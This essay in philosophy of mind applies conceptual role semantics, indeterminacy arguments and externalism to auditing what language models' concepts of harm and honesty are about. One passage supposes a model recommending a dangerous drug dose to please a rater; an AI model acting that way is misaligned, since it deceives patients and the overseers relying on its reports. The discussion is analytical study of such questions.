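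Fodor and Lepore (1999) object in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that similar positions mean little unless the spaces have the same dimensions. Suppose two people place rocks at the same point on scales from hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light. One has no other scales, while the other also has a scale for how alive things are and thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. Their concepts of a rock match on three dimensions, but it would be odd to call them similar. Deciding which dimensions two people must share, and how much each one matters, is the old problem of finding the privileged core.

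Churchland's answer relies on *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998), which gives a measure of similarity that works for networks with different numbers of units. Fodor and Lepore reply that this measure compares the wrong spaces. Each dimension of a neural space is the activity of one neuron, whereas each dimension of a semantic space is a property such as hardness. Brain states could therefore be similar by the neural measure without having similar content.

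This objection also applies to language models, because an activation space is a neural space in Fodor and Lepore's sense. Distances in such a space can still match distances between things in the world. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, cites Abdou and colleagues (2021), who found that activations for colour words were arranged to some degree like the colours themselves. But he warns that matching structures are so common that a match supports a claim about content only if the system uses the match to succeed at a task. Measuring how similar two models are therefore does not establish whether they share a concept.

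Fodor and Lepore also point out that any two things are similar in some respect, and that it can matter which respect it is. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it may look much like one without a tiger. Likewise, a disposition never to state falsehoods resembles honesty, but a seller who has it can still mislead a customer with carefully chosen truths.

### Anchoring the network in the world

Comparing beliefs directly is circular. Two people seem to have similar concepts of a cat because both believe that cats are mammals and make good pets. But a holist can't say that they share these beliefs unless they already share the concepts of a mammal and a pet.

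The two-factor theory lets us compare concepts by what they refer to, even when the beliefs involving them differ. Block's example is someone who first asserts that toads cause warts and later denies it. The narrow role of "toad" has changed, but the word still refers to toads, so the person now denies what they once asserted. We can also call two narrow roles similar when they contain mostly the same inferences, counting inferences as the same if their words refer to the same things. A tester who questions a model in English does something like this by assuming that "patient" in the model's answers refers to patients.

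The solution depends on keeping reference outside the holistic network. If every part of one of Harman's long-armed roles affects meaning, a difference in belief still changes the whole meaning. Block, who had earlier treated the one-factor and two-factor theories as equivalent, retracts that here. Fodor and Lepore ask what would hold the two factors together, and why a sentence couldn't have the inferential role of "water is wet" but be true only if four is a prime number. Block replies that this is a puzzle for anyone who believes in both roles and truth conditions. The puzzle becomes a practical difficulty with the concept of harm. A person and a model can disagree about harm if both of their concepts refer to harm, but the model's concept may refer to what raters disapprove of, and the same internal role may be compatible with several such referents.

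The argument for holism also has a gap, because a change in one inference need not change a concept's meaning, even if every inference contributes to it. Every vote contributes to the result of an election, but changing one vote usually leaves the winner the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that holism follows only if each difference in what determines meaning produces a difference in meaning. To show that systems with different inferences can share a concept, role theorists would need something like an electoral rule that determines which sets of inferences yield the same concept.

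### Why agreement on most inferences is not enough

The simplest rule is that two models share a concept if they agree on enough of the inferences involving it. Suppose a tester gives three models the same 100 inferences about honesty, records which ones each model accepts, and requires at least 85 per cent agreement. Models A and B differ on 10 inferences, and B and C differ on 10 others. By this rule, A and B share the concept, and so do B and C, because each pair agrees on 90. But A and C differ on 20, so they agree on only 80 and don't share it.

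If A has the same concept as B, and B has the same concept as C, then A has the same concept as C. Agreement above a threshold doesn't guarantee this, even if the threshold is high. Suppose models share a concept when they agree on at least 99 of 100 inferences. If A and B differ on one inference, and B and C differ on another, each pair shares the concept, but A and C agree on only 98 inferences and so don't. Only a threshold of 100 per cent avoids the problem for every possible set of models, and that is holism again, because models would then have to agree on every inference to share a concept.

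The score also depends on which inferences the tester chose. Adding 100 easy ones that all three models accept would bring A and C to 180 out of 200, or 90 per cent, which is enough to pass. The count treats all inferences alike, so a model that has changed its view of 10 party games gets the same score as one that now approves of 10 kinds of fraud.

A measure of similarity can still serve a stated purpose. A company that wants its customer-service model to disclose product faults can choose inferences about disclosure, give more weight to the serious ones and compare every candidate with A. B then passes and C fails, although B is as similar to C as it is to A. The company can justify this cutoff by what it needs the model to do, without claiming that it marks the boundary of the concept of honesty. Some holists argue similarly about conversation. Someone offering sugar for coffee needs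 the listener to share the belief that sugar is sweet, but not that it comes from cane.

### What an audit has to specify

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, forces these choices because it changes what the model infers. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on records of business negotiations. The original model judged a buyer dishonest for saying her limit was £900 when it was £1,000, but the fine-tuned model doesn't. It may have learned that experienced negotiators never take such statements at face value, and so infer that the buyer deceived nobody. Or it may have stopped treating deception as dishonest when money is at stake.

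A tester can separate these possibilities by changing the case so that the seller is a novice who believes the buyer. If the model calls the buyer dishonest, it has kept the link between honesty and deception and changed a belief about negotiators. If it still doesn't call the buyer dishonest, the link has weakened. But the tester can interpret the results this way only because they have already decided that the link matters more to honesty than the verdict on negotiators does.

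An audit should therefore state in advance which inferences the concept can lose. It could plausibly lose the step to "he was dishonest" from "he bluffed at poker", or the step to "she was dishonest" from "she kept the surprise party secret". But it would become useless for the tester's purpose if it lost the step from "he said what he believed was false so that she would believe it, and she trusted him to tell the truth". The step from "he left out a fact that she would have wanted to know" is harder to classify, and testers concerned with medical advice may treat it differently from testers concerned with sales. If Quine is right, no further fact about meaning will settle whose list is correct. Testers can still have good reasons for a list, if Boghossian is right, without showing that everything on it is analytic.

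The audit also has to specify a baseline. A developer who compares each update only with the previous version could approve five successive updates that each change a different 10 of 100 inferences. Every check would show 90 per cent agreement, but the final model would agree with the original on only 50 of the 100. Reusing an old honesty probe could also miss a change. If its test examples include no negotiations, the probe could score as well as before on a model that no longer classifies deceiving a novice negotiator as dishonest.

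## Indeterminacy and how many meanings fit one role

A model could accept every inference about harm that people accept, and its concept might still not be about harm. This is the problem of indeterminacy, in which the facts about a concept's role fit several incompatible meanings equally well. It is the opposite of the problem raised by holism, that a concept's role may be so specific that no two systems share it. Philosophers have given four main arguments for indeterminacy, each leaving less of a concept's meaning fixed than the one before.

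### From translation to permutation

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "gavagai" could also mean "attached rabbit part" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life". The linguist can find out when speakers agree to "gavagai", but this doesn't settle which meaning is right, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts and a rabbit stage. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't help until the linguist has translated "the same as", and someone who prefers rabbit parts can translate it as "part of the same animal as". Quine concluded that rival translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them right.

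This much indeterminacy need not be a problem for value learning, because a model whose concept applied to stages of injuries rather than to whole injuries would still protect the same patients.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam found rival readings that differ far more. His permutation argument, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), works even for a world with only three things: arsenic (a), bleach (b) and camomile tea (c). On the ordinary reading, each name refers to its own substance, and "harmful" is true of a and b. A rival reading shifts every name and predicate one step round, from a to b, from b to c and from c to a.

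| Expression | Ordinary reading | Shifted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Arsenic" | a | b |
| "Bleach" | b | c |
| "Camomile" | c | a |
| "Harmful" | a and b | b and c |

"Arsenic is harmful" is still true, because "arsenic" now refers to bleach and "harmful" still covers bleach. "Camomile is harmful" is still false, because "camomile" now refers to arsenic, which "harmful" no longer covers. "Exactly two things are harmful" also remains true. For a phrase like "deadlier than", the shift applies to both members of each pair.

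The trick works for any number of things. Write $\pi$ for the shift, $n$ for the thing a name refers to and $H$ for the set of harmful things. Because $\pi$ never sends two things to the same place,

$$n \in H \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \pi(n) \in \pi(H)$$

Sentences built with "not", "and", "all" or "some" then also keep their truth values. Putnam applied the shift to every possible situation as well as the actual one, so necessary truths remain necessary. An inference that always preserves truth on the ordinary reading also does so on the shifted one. Applying the shift to a language model changes none of its weights, activations or outputs. If narrow role were all there is to meaning, we could just as well say that a model that warns people about arsenic has a concept of harm that covers camomile tea but not arsenic.

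Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, uses a similar idea to argue that language models understand nothing. He imagines two communities, such as humans and intelligent ants, that share no concepts but happen to have the same number of them, use the same words, and combine those words with the same probabilities. A model trained on one community's text would lack the information to determine whose concepts its words express. Nissani's only support for this coincidence is that it is possible, whereas Putnam's construction guarantees a rival reading without a second community. Nissani also assumes that people have an internal store of concepts and that models have none, but the assumption about models is hard to reconcile with features like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

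### What bare structure leaves open

Putnam's shift keeps the truth values of sentences fixed. An older objection suggests that if we know only the structure of the world, there is hardly anything for our sentences to be true or false about. Bertrand Russell had argued that physics can tell us only the structure of things we don't perceive. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that this amounts to knowing almost nothing about them.

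Two collections have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that a relation holds in one exactly where a matching relation holds in the other. Newman's example is a map of acquaintances, with a dot for each person and a line between each pair who know each other. If A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and no other pair is acquainted, the map is a ring. But any four things form a ring under some relation. For a teapot, a river, a Tuesday and the number nine, we can define a relation that links each to the next and the last to the first, and links nothing else. Someone who learns only that some relation arranges four things in a ring therefore learns only that there are four of them.

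Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, restate the objection for the kind of statement that Lewis's method produces. If we replace only "consent" with a variable, the statement still has substantial content, since "patient" and "surgeon" keep their ordinary meanings. If we replace every term, it means only that some things stand in relations with a certain pattern, which is true of any collection with enough members. A description of a model's internal connections without outside labels is a statement of this second kind when we read it as a description of the world.

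Saying that he meant real relations, not arbitrary lists of pairs, would not have helped Russell, because Newman showed how to construct a real relation with the required pattern. Newman labelled the things with Greek and Latin letters and related those whose labels came from different alphabets. Nor would it have helped Russell to say that he meant the important relation. If all we know about relations is which things they connect, we have no basis for ranking them by importance, and Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic quality of the world.

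### Finite use and endless rules

These three arguments assume that there is a definite role. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) questions that assumption. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. They may have used "plus" to mean addition or "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. For 68 and 57, they should answer 125 if they meant addition and 5 if they meant quus, but their past answers fit both rules and so don't settle which they meant. Sums with larger numbers would rule out this version of quus, but endless others would fit the longer record.

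Kripke objected to the reply that the person was disposed to answer 125 all along, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. The reply looks even stronger for a language model, because its weights determine how its features respond to every possible input, including those nobody has tried, but the objection still applies. Suppose a harm feature stays inactive when a story about a poisoning is in Welsh. The same weights are compatible with the feature representing harm and failing to detect it in Welsh, or representing harm-except-in-Welsh and responding correctly every time.

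Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss this problem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, for networks that almost carry out some algorithm. If a network departs from the algorithm on one input, a second algorithm with that exception written into it fits the network perfectly. We can say that the network made an error only if we prefer the first algorithm, even though it describes the network less accurately. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we might prefer it because it is simpler, or because the larger system treats the odd response as something to correct. The solution Kripke found in Wittgenstein appeals instead to agreement within a community. In value learning, that risks defining harm as whatever raters agree it is.

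### What the replies cost

The most direct reply to Putnam is that causes connect words to things. Arsenic, not bleach, causes people to say "arsenic", and people who fear harm keep arsenic, not camomile, out of the teapot. If these links at input and output are fixed, the shifted reading fails. Putnam answered that the shift can reinterpret the word "causes" too. His critics replied that causation itself fixes reference, whatever the word "causes" means, and this seems right. But they still have to specify which cause fixes the reference. *The Concept of Representation in ML* describes theories that select the cause by the representation's function, which is the job it does in the larger system. If avoiding harm and avoiding disapproval worked equally well in training, the function may not determine whether the representation refers to harm or disapproval.

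Williams's condition that a system must use a structural match to succeed at a task also offers a reply to Newman, because it singles out one relation. A rat's brain has place cells, each most active in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. In several models of route planning, the rat finds short routes by exploiting this match with space. Williams adds that a match with one structure may be a by-product of a match with another that better explains what the system does. This is a serious possibility for harm, because the things that harm people and the things people call harmful are similar in structure.

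David Lewis replied to Putnam in the 1980s that some properties are more natural than others, because they mark real similarities between things rather than arbitrary collections. Other things being equal, he argued, a word refers to the most natural property that fits its use. This counts against both the shifted reading and quus, but it requires accepting as a basic fact about the world something very like the importance that Newman called absurd. Research on natural latents, abstractions that different learners should arrive at independently, may offer a more testable substitute. Even so, naturalness may not help value learning distinguish harm from disapproval, since disapproval is a fairly natural property of human reactions and it isn't obvious that harm is more natural.

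The principle of charity, associated with the philosopher Donald Davidson, favours interpretations on which a speaker's beliefs are mostly true and reasonable. In its simplest form it can't exclude the shifted reading, because that reading makes exactly the same sentences true. It does better if it also requires beliefs to make sense given the speaker's experience, since watching arsenic kill someone gives no reason to fear camomile. But a tester who assumes that a model wants roughly what people want can't then use the resulting interpretation as evidence that it does.

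### Radical interpretation of a model

Davidson proposed charity as part of radical interpretation, the project of working out from scratch what someone believes, wants and means. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adapts the project to AI. Davidson allowed his interpreter only facts about behaviour. Lewis's interpreter knows everything about a person as a physical system and has to derive their beliefs, desires and meanings from that. Chalmers starts from computational facts about a system and relevant facts about its environment. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. The interpreter has to derive the system's propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case, from all these facts.

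Chalmers's long-term aim is a thought log, a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning and an 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will achieve it. Finding the system's concepts isn't enough to produce such a log. If features for killing and for humans are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A representation of a war could belong to a belief that one has started or to a goal of starting one.

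Access to a system's internal states should remove some indeterminacy. A model might recommend a drug dose because it believes the dose is safe and wants the patient to recover, or because it believes the dose is dangerous and wants to please a rater who thinks it is safe. Davidson's interpreter could only wait for more behaviour to tell these explanations apart, but Chalmers's interpreter can look for an internal state that carries the information that the dose is dangerous.

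The interpreter needs a theory of content to work out what such a state represents, and Chalmers says nobody has a complete one. Theories based on information, or what a state correlates with, work well for perception but less well for concepts like democracy. Theories based on use handle abstract concepts better but often leave their content indeterminate, so theorists increasingly combine the two. For the concept of harm, combining them helps only where the correlations or the uses distinguish harm from rival meanings.

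### Counting the explanations of a small network

Chalmers includes the algorithm a system is running among the facts the interpreter starts with. Experiments on small networks suggest that there may not be a single, definite fact about which algorithm that is. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They searched in two directions to see whether standard tests would single out one algorithm and one place in the network where it runs.

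- **From the network to the algorithm.** They listed every circuit, meaning a part of the network that connects inputs to output, and kept those that computed XOR without error when run alone. They then labelled each unit with a logical operation in every way consistent with its activations. There were 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 labellings each.
- **From the algorithm to the network.** They took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of units that matched the intermediate steps. They tested each match with interchange interventions, replacing a group's activations with those from a run on a different input and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 mappings with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

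Together these make more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network, most of them incompatible with one another. A single circuit can be labelled in several ways. Suppose a unit takes two binary inputs, and its activation is 0.1 when neither is 1, 0.5 when one is, and 0.9 when both are. The unit computes OR if activations above 0.3 count as "on", but AND if only those above 0.7 do.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the other search. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but selecting the simplest explanation still left more than one. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. These are toy systems, and nobody can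 run such a search on a language model. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why it would.

### When any algorithm fits any network

The interchange test comes from causal abstraction, a theory on which a network implements an algorithm if some map translates the network's states into the algorithm's states, so that intervening on one has the corresponding effect on the other. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations of the activation space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the theory becomes trivial if any map is allowed. Under a few assumptions, any network that solves a task then counts as implementing any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer can lead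 to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, this is because an unrestricted map can carry out the algorithm itself. Each input produces a distinct activation pattern in the network, which is all the map needs to identify the input, work out what the algorithm would do, and select an activation that makes the network give that answer.

Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They gave language models sentences in which two friends find something and one gives it to the other, and the models had to name the recipient. The algorithm's one intermediate step recorded the order of the names. With a complex enough map, the match reached 100 per cent even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model.

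This closely resembles Newman's point that any collection with enough members has any chosen structure under some relation. Similarly, any network with enough distinct states implements any suitable algorithm under some map. In both cases, we learn little from the existence of a relation or map until we limit which ones count. Allowing only linear maps sets such a limit, as naturalness does in Lewis's reply to Putnam. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy.

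Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to older arguments by Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs any program. They accept that even a contrived map lets a researcher control the network, but they think it does not let the researcher predict how the network will handle new inputs. They imagine a child who sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and says whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. If she first judges whether each pair matches, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. Evidence from Sutter and colleagues fits this view, because complex maps trained on one set of names failed on new names.

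Prediction is therefore a good way to reject contrived mechanisms. It is less useful for choosing between harm and disapproval, because both readings make the same predictions in every new case where harm and disapproval still go together.

### Several mechanisms or several contents

Several mechanisms can fill one role, and this may be harmless. All 85 circuits compute XOR, just as people can multiply by different methods and get the same product. If a model had three circuits that each detected harm, it would still detect harm. But duplication could cause practical trouble, since deleting one circuit might leave the others working, and the circuits might give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control a system.

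The problem is much more serious if one mechanism can have several contents. Researchers might locate a direction exactly, know all its causes and effects inside the model, and still not know whether it is about harm or disapproval. For example, suppose an electronic gate's output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. If high stands for "true", the gate computes "and". If low stands for "true", the output is true whenever at least one input is, so the same gate computes "or". Méloux and colleagues treated this kind of relabelling as trivial and excluded it from their counts. That was reasonable for counting algorithms, but their figures therefore largely omit the kind of non-uniqueness that would leave meaning indeterminate.

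The gate's surroundings can settle the matter. If each input comes from a door sensor that sends a high voltage when the door is closed, a high output indicates that both doors are closed. Geiger and colleagues similarly assume that the inputs in the picture task stand for shapes and faces and that the output stands for a verdict. Given that assumption, the role of the step in between makes it represent sameness. Role theory is most convincing in cases like these, but it works here by taking the content of the inputs and outputs for granted.

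*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* defends the opposite view, that relations inside a network are enough.

This 2025 paper reports that decoders can recover what a network's states represent from those relations, and that the decoders work across networks with different designs. This is good evidence that the relations are distinctive enough to tell one state from another. But the decoder chooses among contents researchers have already specified. It could not identify a feature as being about disapproval unless they had included disapproval among the options.

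### Stating the assumptions

In statistics, evidence identifies a quantity if only one value fits the evidence under stated assumptions. Two position papers from 2026 argue that interpretability researchers should state such assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want every paper that makes a causal claim about a model to list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how its conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on identification assumptions. Five treated a good test score, such as a large effect from an intervention, as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true. The sample was small and hand-picked, and a further check of 30 papers used only titles, abstracts and publication details, so the figures don't show how common the problem is. The XOR experiment illustrates why the problem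 matters, since thousands of incompatible explanations passed the tests.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to specify the quantity they want to know, the interventions that bear on it, and the equivalence class, the set of hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. They compare such hypotheses to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be distinguished with a magnet. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that readers could interpret about half as stronger than the evidence supported.

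For a harm direction, the equivalence class would include disapproval and the other rival readings. Joshi and colleagues explain that making such a class smaller requires examples in which one concept changes without the other, because their method cannot separate a text's sentiment from its topic if the two always change together. Cases in which harm and disapproval diverge can likewise separate those two readings, but they cannot exclude Putnam's shifted reading, because in every situation it makes the same sentences true as the ordinary reading does. Excluding it depends on how the model is connected to arsenic, bleach and camomile themselves.

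## Externalism and what lies outside the model

Externalism is the view that the content of a thinker's concepts depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, history or community. If it is correct, a model's connections to arsenic, bleach and camomile help determine what its concept of harm is about, and someone could know every activation in the model without knowing what the concept is about. The best-known arguments for the view are two thought experiments from the 1970s.

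### Twin Earth and arthritis

Hilary Putnam (1975) imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that matches ours except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes is XYZ, a compound that looks and tastes like H₂O. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a speaker on each planet would believe that water quenches thirst and falls as rain, and would draw the same inferences from the word. But "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. A traveller from Earth who called a Twin Earth lake water would be mistaken, even if nobody could tell.

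Tyler Burge (1979) described a case that depends on how other people use a word rather than on a hidden substance. A patient who has had arthritis in his wrists for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts that his belief was false. Burge then supposes that the same man, with the same body and experiences, had grown up among people who also use "arthritis" for pains in the thigh. The word would then have meant something else, so what he told the doctor would have been true and would not have been about arthritis. This case is closer to harm and consent, which involve no hidden substance, although a variant of Twin Earth called Moral Twin Earth raises doubts about whether value words get their meaning the way "water" does.

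Suppose two companies start with the same weights and train on the same text in the same order. One company then has clinicians find out what happened to patients and give low scores to advice that injured them. The other asks people which answers they like. By coincidence the scores agree on every example, so the two models end up with identical weights. If training history helps to fix content, one model's harm feature could be about injury and the other's about what people like, and no probe, intervention or other inspection of the models' internals would reveal the difference.

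Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, uses a similar case to object to externalism. Two companies fine-tune copies of one model, one to make it non-sexist and the other to make it socialist, and the resulting models happen to be identical. He thinks it absurd to say that their identical outputs would mean different things. The case is odd, but Burge's patient case is odd in the same way, and many philosophers accept Burge's verdict. How odd it is also depends on which outside facts matter. Philosophers have proposed three main candidates: where a word came from, whom its users defer to, and what selection or learning shaped a state to do.

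### Where a word came from

Saul Kripke suggested that a name gets its reference when someone attaches it to a thing, and keeps it as speakers pass the name on. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) illustrates this with a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though the only thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. The name refers to Peano when Luke uses it because of how earlier speakers used it. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the name in it would not refer to anyone, because the ants have no connection to those speakers.

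Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models may be more like Luke than like the ants. They answer worries like the one about the octopus by arguing that the text a model learns from comes with a history of use, which can fix what words refer to even for someone who knows nothing about that history. On this view, never having tasted an apple need not stop a model from referring to apples, just as never having met Peano doesn't stop Luke from referring to him. They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer, because a model might not belong to a speech community in the way this requires.

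On this account, pretraining on human text gives a model's word "harm" the reference it has for the people who wrote the text. Reward from raters would probably not change that. If raters trained the model to describe a dangerous dose as harmless, it would be in Luke's position, and its statement about harm would be false. But the account depends on people passing words on to one another, and they don't pass on directions in activation space. A harm feature could inherit its reference only through its links to words such as "harm" and "injury", so there is little reason to think that a direction refers to harm if it triggers refusals but has little connection to those words.

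History also may not single out one referent. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, points out that oxygen appears in the history of the word "water" wherever H₂O does, because every molecule of H₂O contains it. History explains why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, but not why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. Ostertag considers whether chemists could fix the referent by using "water" only for pure samples, but chemists also ask for water when they are thirsty, and even in the laboratory they need different levels of purity for different experiments. The same difficulty affects harm, since objections accompany people's uses of "harm" almost as reliably as oxygen accompanies water.

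Ostertag notes that Kripke's own theory also requires whoever learns a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Mandelkern and Linzen think this intention might be minimal, like that of a child who uses words successfully but can't talk about reference, and they leave open whether models have it. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models have this intention, or if reference doesn't require it, but doubts that either is true.

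### Deference to other people

Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because he deferred to people who could tell them apart. Burge's patient likewise let his doctor correct him. Training on feedback produces something similar in a model, which stops applying a word to certain cases after raters give those answers low scores. However, raters may not be the relevant experts. People without medical training, including raters, would defer to pharmacologists on whether a dose harms patients.

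Deference can also work in two ways, which Cappelen and Dever (2024) distinguish in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* when they discuss how people might borrow words from an AI. Suppose an AI's red light flashes at things with some property that we have no word for. We could define "gloobish" as "having whatever feature the AI picks out when its red light flashes", which makes the deference part of the meaning. Or our deference could give "gloobish" the same meaning as the AI's signal, so that the word stands for the property without mentioning the AI.

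For a model that defers to raters, this distinction determines whether "harmful" refers to disapproval or to harm. If deference is part of the meaning, "harmful" means "what raters call harmful", and the raters can't be wrong. If deference only supplies the meaning, "harmful" means what the raters' own word means, and they can misapply it like anyone else. The model can't learn from a low score which kind of deference to adopt. A tester could look for a difference by telling the model that the raters had misread the dose on a label. A model that defers in the second way has reason to set their verdict aside.

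### What training selected a state to track

Teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s, explains a state's content by its function. It offers an answer to the disjunction problem about the horse in poor light. On this view, the state that the horse sets off represents dogs because evolution or learning selected it for responding to dogs, so the horse causes a mistake. *The Concept of Representation in ML* adds that content also depends on which parts of the system use the state and what they are set up to do with it.

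Williams takes an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Frogs snap at small black flying things, and this habit survived because those things were usually flies, which fed the frogs. A frog that catches a black speck with no nutritional value has therefore failed, even though it responded to its usual cue.

A well-known objection is Donald Davidson's Swampman (1987). Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. The copy talks and acts as the person would, but nothing selected its states for anything, so classical teleosemantics implies that they have no content. A computer that wrote random numbers to a file could, by enormous coincidence, produce the weights of a trained model. Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they acquire it as he learns from success and failure. The accidental model would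 have less opportunity to acquire content this way if nobody trained it further.

What a real model's states have the function of tracking depends on its training. Williams argues that pretraining rewards probable text, whether or not it is true. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A model whose function is to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", but a model whose function is to give true answers would fail if it gave that answer.

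Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that feedback from raters can supply the second function. The problem is how the lists of numbers inside a model could be about anything beyond other numbers. They reject several popular solutions because these only link one representation to another, as when a system connects words to images. They hold that a state refers to something only if it has both an informational link to that thing and a suitable history of learning or selection. The link can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it, and training text can link a model to things in the same way. When raters then reward truthful answers, the facts become the standard for success, so a false answer counts as a failure of the model's function. A model trained on text and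 then on feedback may therefore meet both conditions, while one trained only to match images with captions may fail to.

This argument assumes too quickly that the raters' views match the facts. The scores used to adjust the model come from a second network, called a reward model, that predicts what raters prefer. Williams says that whether an answer is appropriate causally drives this process, which is true when raters can tell, but when they can't, training follows their preferences. For the frog, food made the difference between habits that lasted and habits that died out. For the model, approval makes that difference, so "what raters approve" is at least as good a candidate as "what avoids harm" for the content that training selected.

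But this reasoning also supports contents other than approval. If the reward model predicts the raters wrongly, training follows the reward model's score, so the content might be the score itself. By the same logic, the frog's state might represent reproductive success rather than food. A defender of the harm reading can also appeal to a larger selection process, in which developers choose the raters, write their instructions and discard models that turn out to be dangerous, partly to prevent harm. Under teleosemantics, it is unclear which of these processes fixes the content. The harm reading is more plausible where developers checked ratings against what happened to people and corrected the ones that were wrong.

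The same ambiguity arises in a much simpler system. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe an imaginary program, SmartCredit, that gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550. Its makers trained it on millions of old cases to match the scores human assessors had given. With other training data, the same network might have predicted people's favourite films, so its design doesn't make 550 a credit score. The training history helps to explain why it is one, but it fits two readings of the score about equally well: "how creditworthy Lucie is" and "what an assessor would have said about Lucie".

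Some of a model's features for harm may also form during pretraining, before any rater is involved. Williams thinks such features could represent the world as a step towards predicting text, or could represent only patterns among words. To find out which, he proposes an experiment on cases where the two diverge. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match either the real capitals or the word patterns, and see which adjustment improves performance more. Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this when they pushed the activations for city names away from the cities' true coordinates, which made two models worse at naming the right countries. They didn't test word patterns as a rival explanation. Williams also objects that they scored the answers for truth. He thinks they should have scored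 how probable the answers were, because both models had only been pretrained. So even when researchers experiment on a model's internals, they need to know how it was trained to decide what counts as better performance.

### Six positions on reference

Søgaard sorts the debate about language models into five existing positions and adds his own:

1. Models manipulate symbols, and their words have no meaning.
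2. Their words have inferential roles but don't refer to anything.
3. Their words also refer, because the model's internal structure matches the structure of the world.
4. Their words also refer, but because of chains of communication that lead back to people.
5. Only chatbots trained on human feedback have words that refer.
6. Models and chatbots alike have words that refer, through both internal structure and outside causes.

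He places Mandelkern and Linzen in the fourth group and Coelho Mollo and Millière in the fifth, although the latter also allow for reference without feedback in some cases. He argues against the view that only chatbots refer by imagining a model so good at conversation that training on feedback changes none of its weights. On that view, the resulting chatbot's words would refer and the original model's would not, although the two are identical. If people then copied both models' files across the internet, the meaning of each copy's words would depend on which file it came from.

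His objection to relying on communication alone is stronger. Two models train on the same data from different random starting points, and both learn to complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one by linking slamming with doors and the other by linking Benny with doors. Their outside histories are the same, so a purely external theory gives no reason to say that the first understands the sentence better. Under such a theory, even a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would count as understanding. Similarly, two models could train on the same text with the same raters, and one could develop a feature for injury while the other developed one for menacing vocabulary. Outside facts are therefore not enough to determine content either.

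Søgaard's combined position avoids this problem by using both kinds of fact. He suggests that internal structure is the natural way to fix the content of colour words, and chains of communication the natural way to fix that of proper names. His evidence for the internal part is that researchers can match the representations of models trained on different languages, and those of language models and image models, without being told which items correspond. He acknowledges that this supports a weak kind of reference, to other representations of the world rather than to the world itself.

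### Alien content and value alignment

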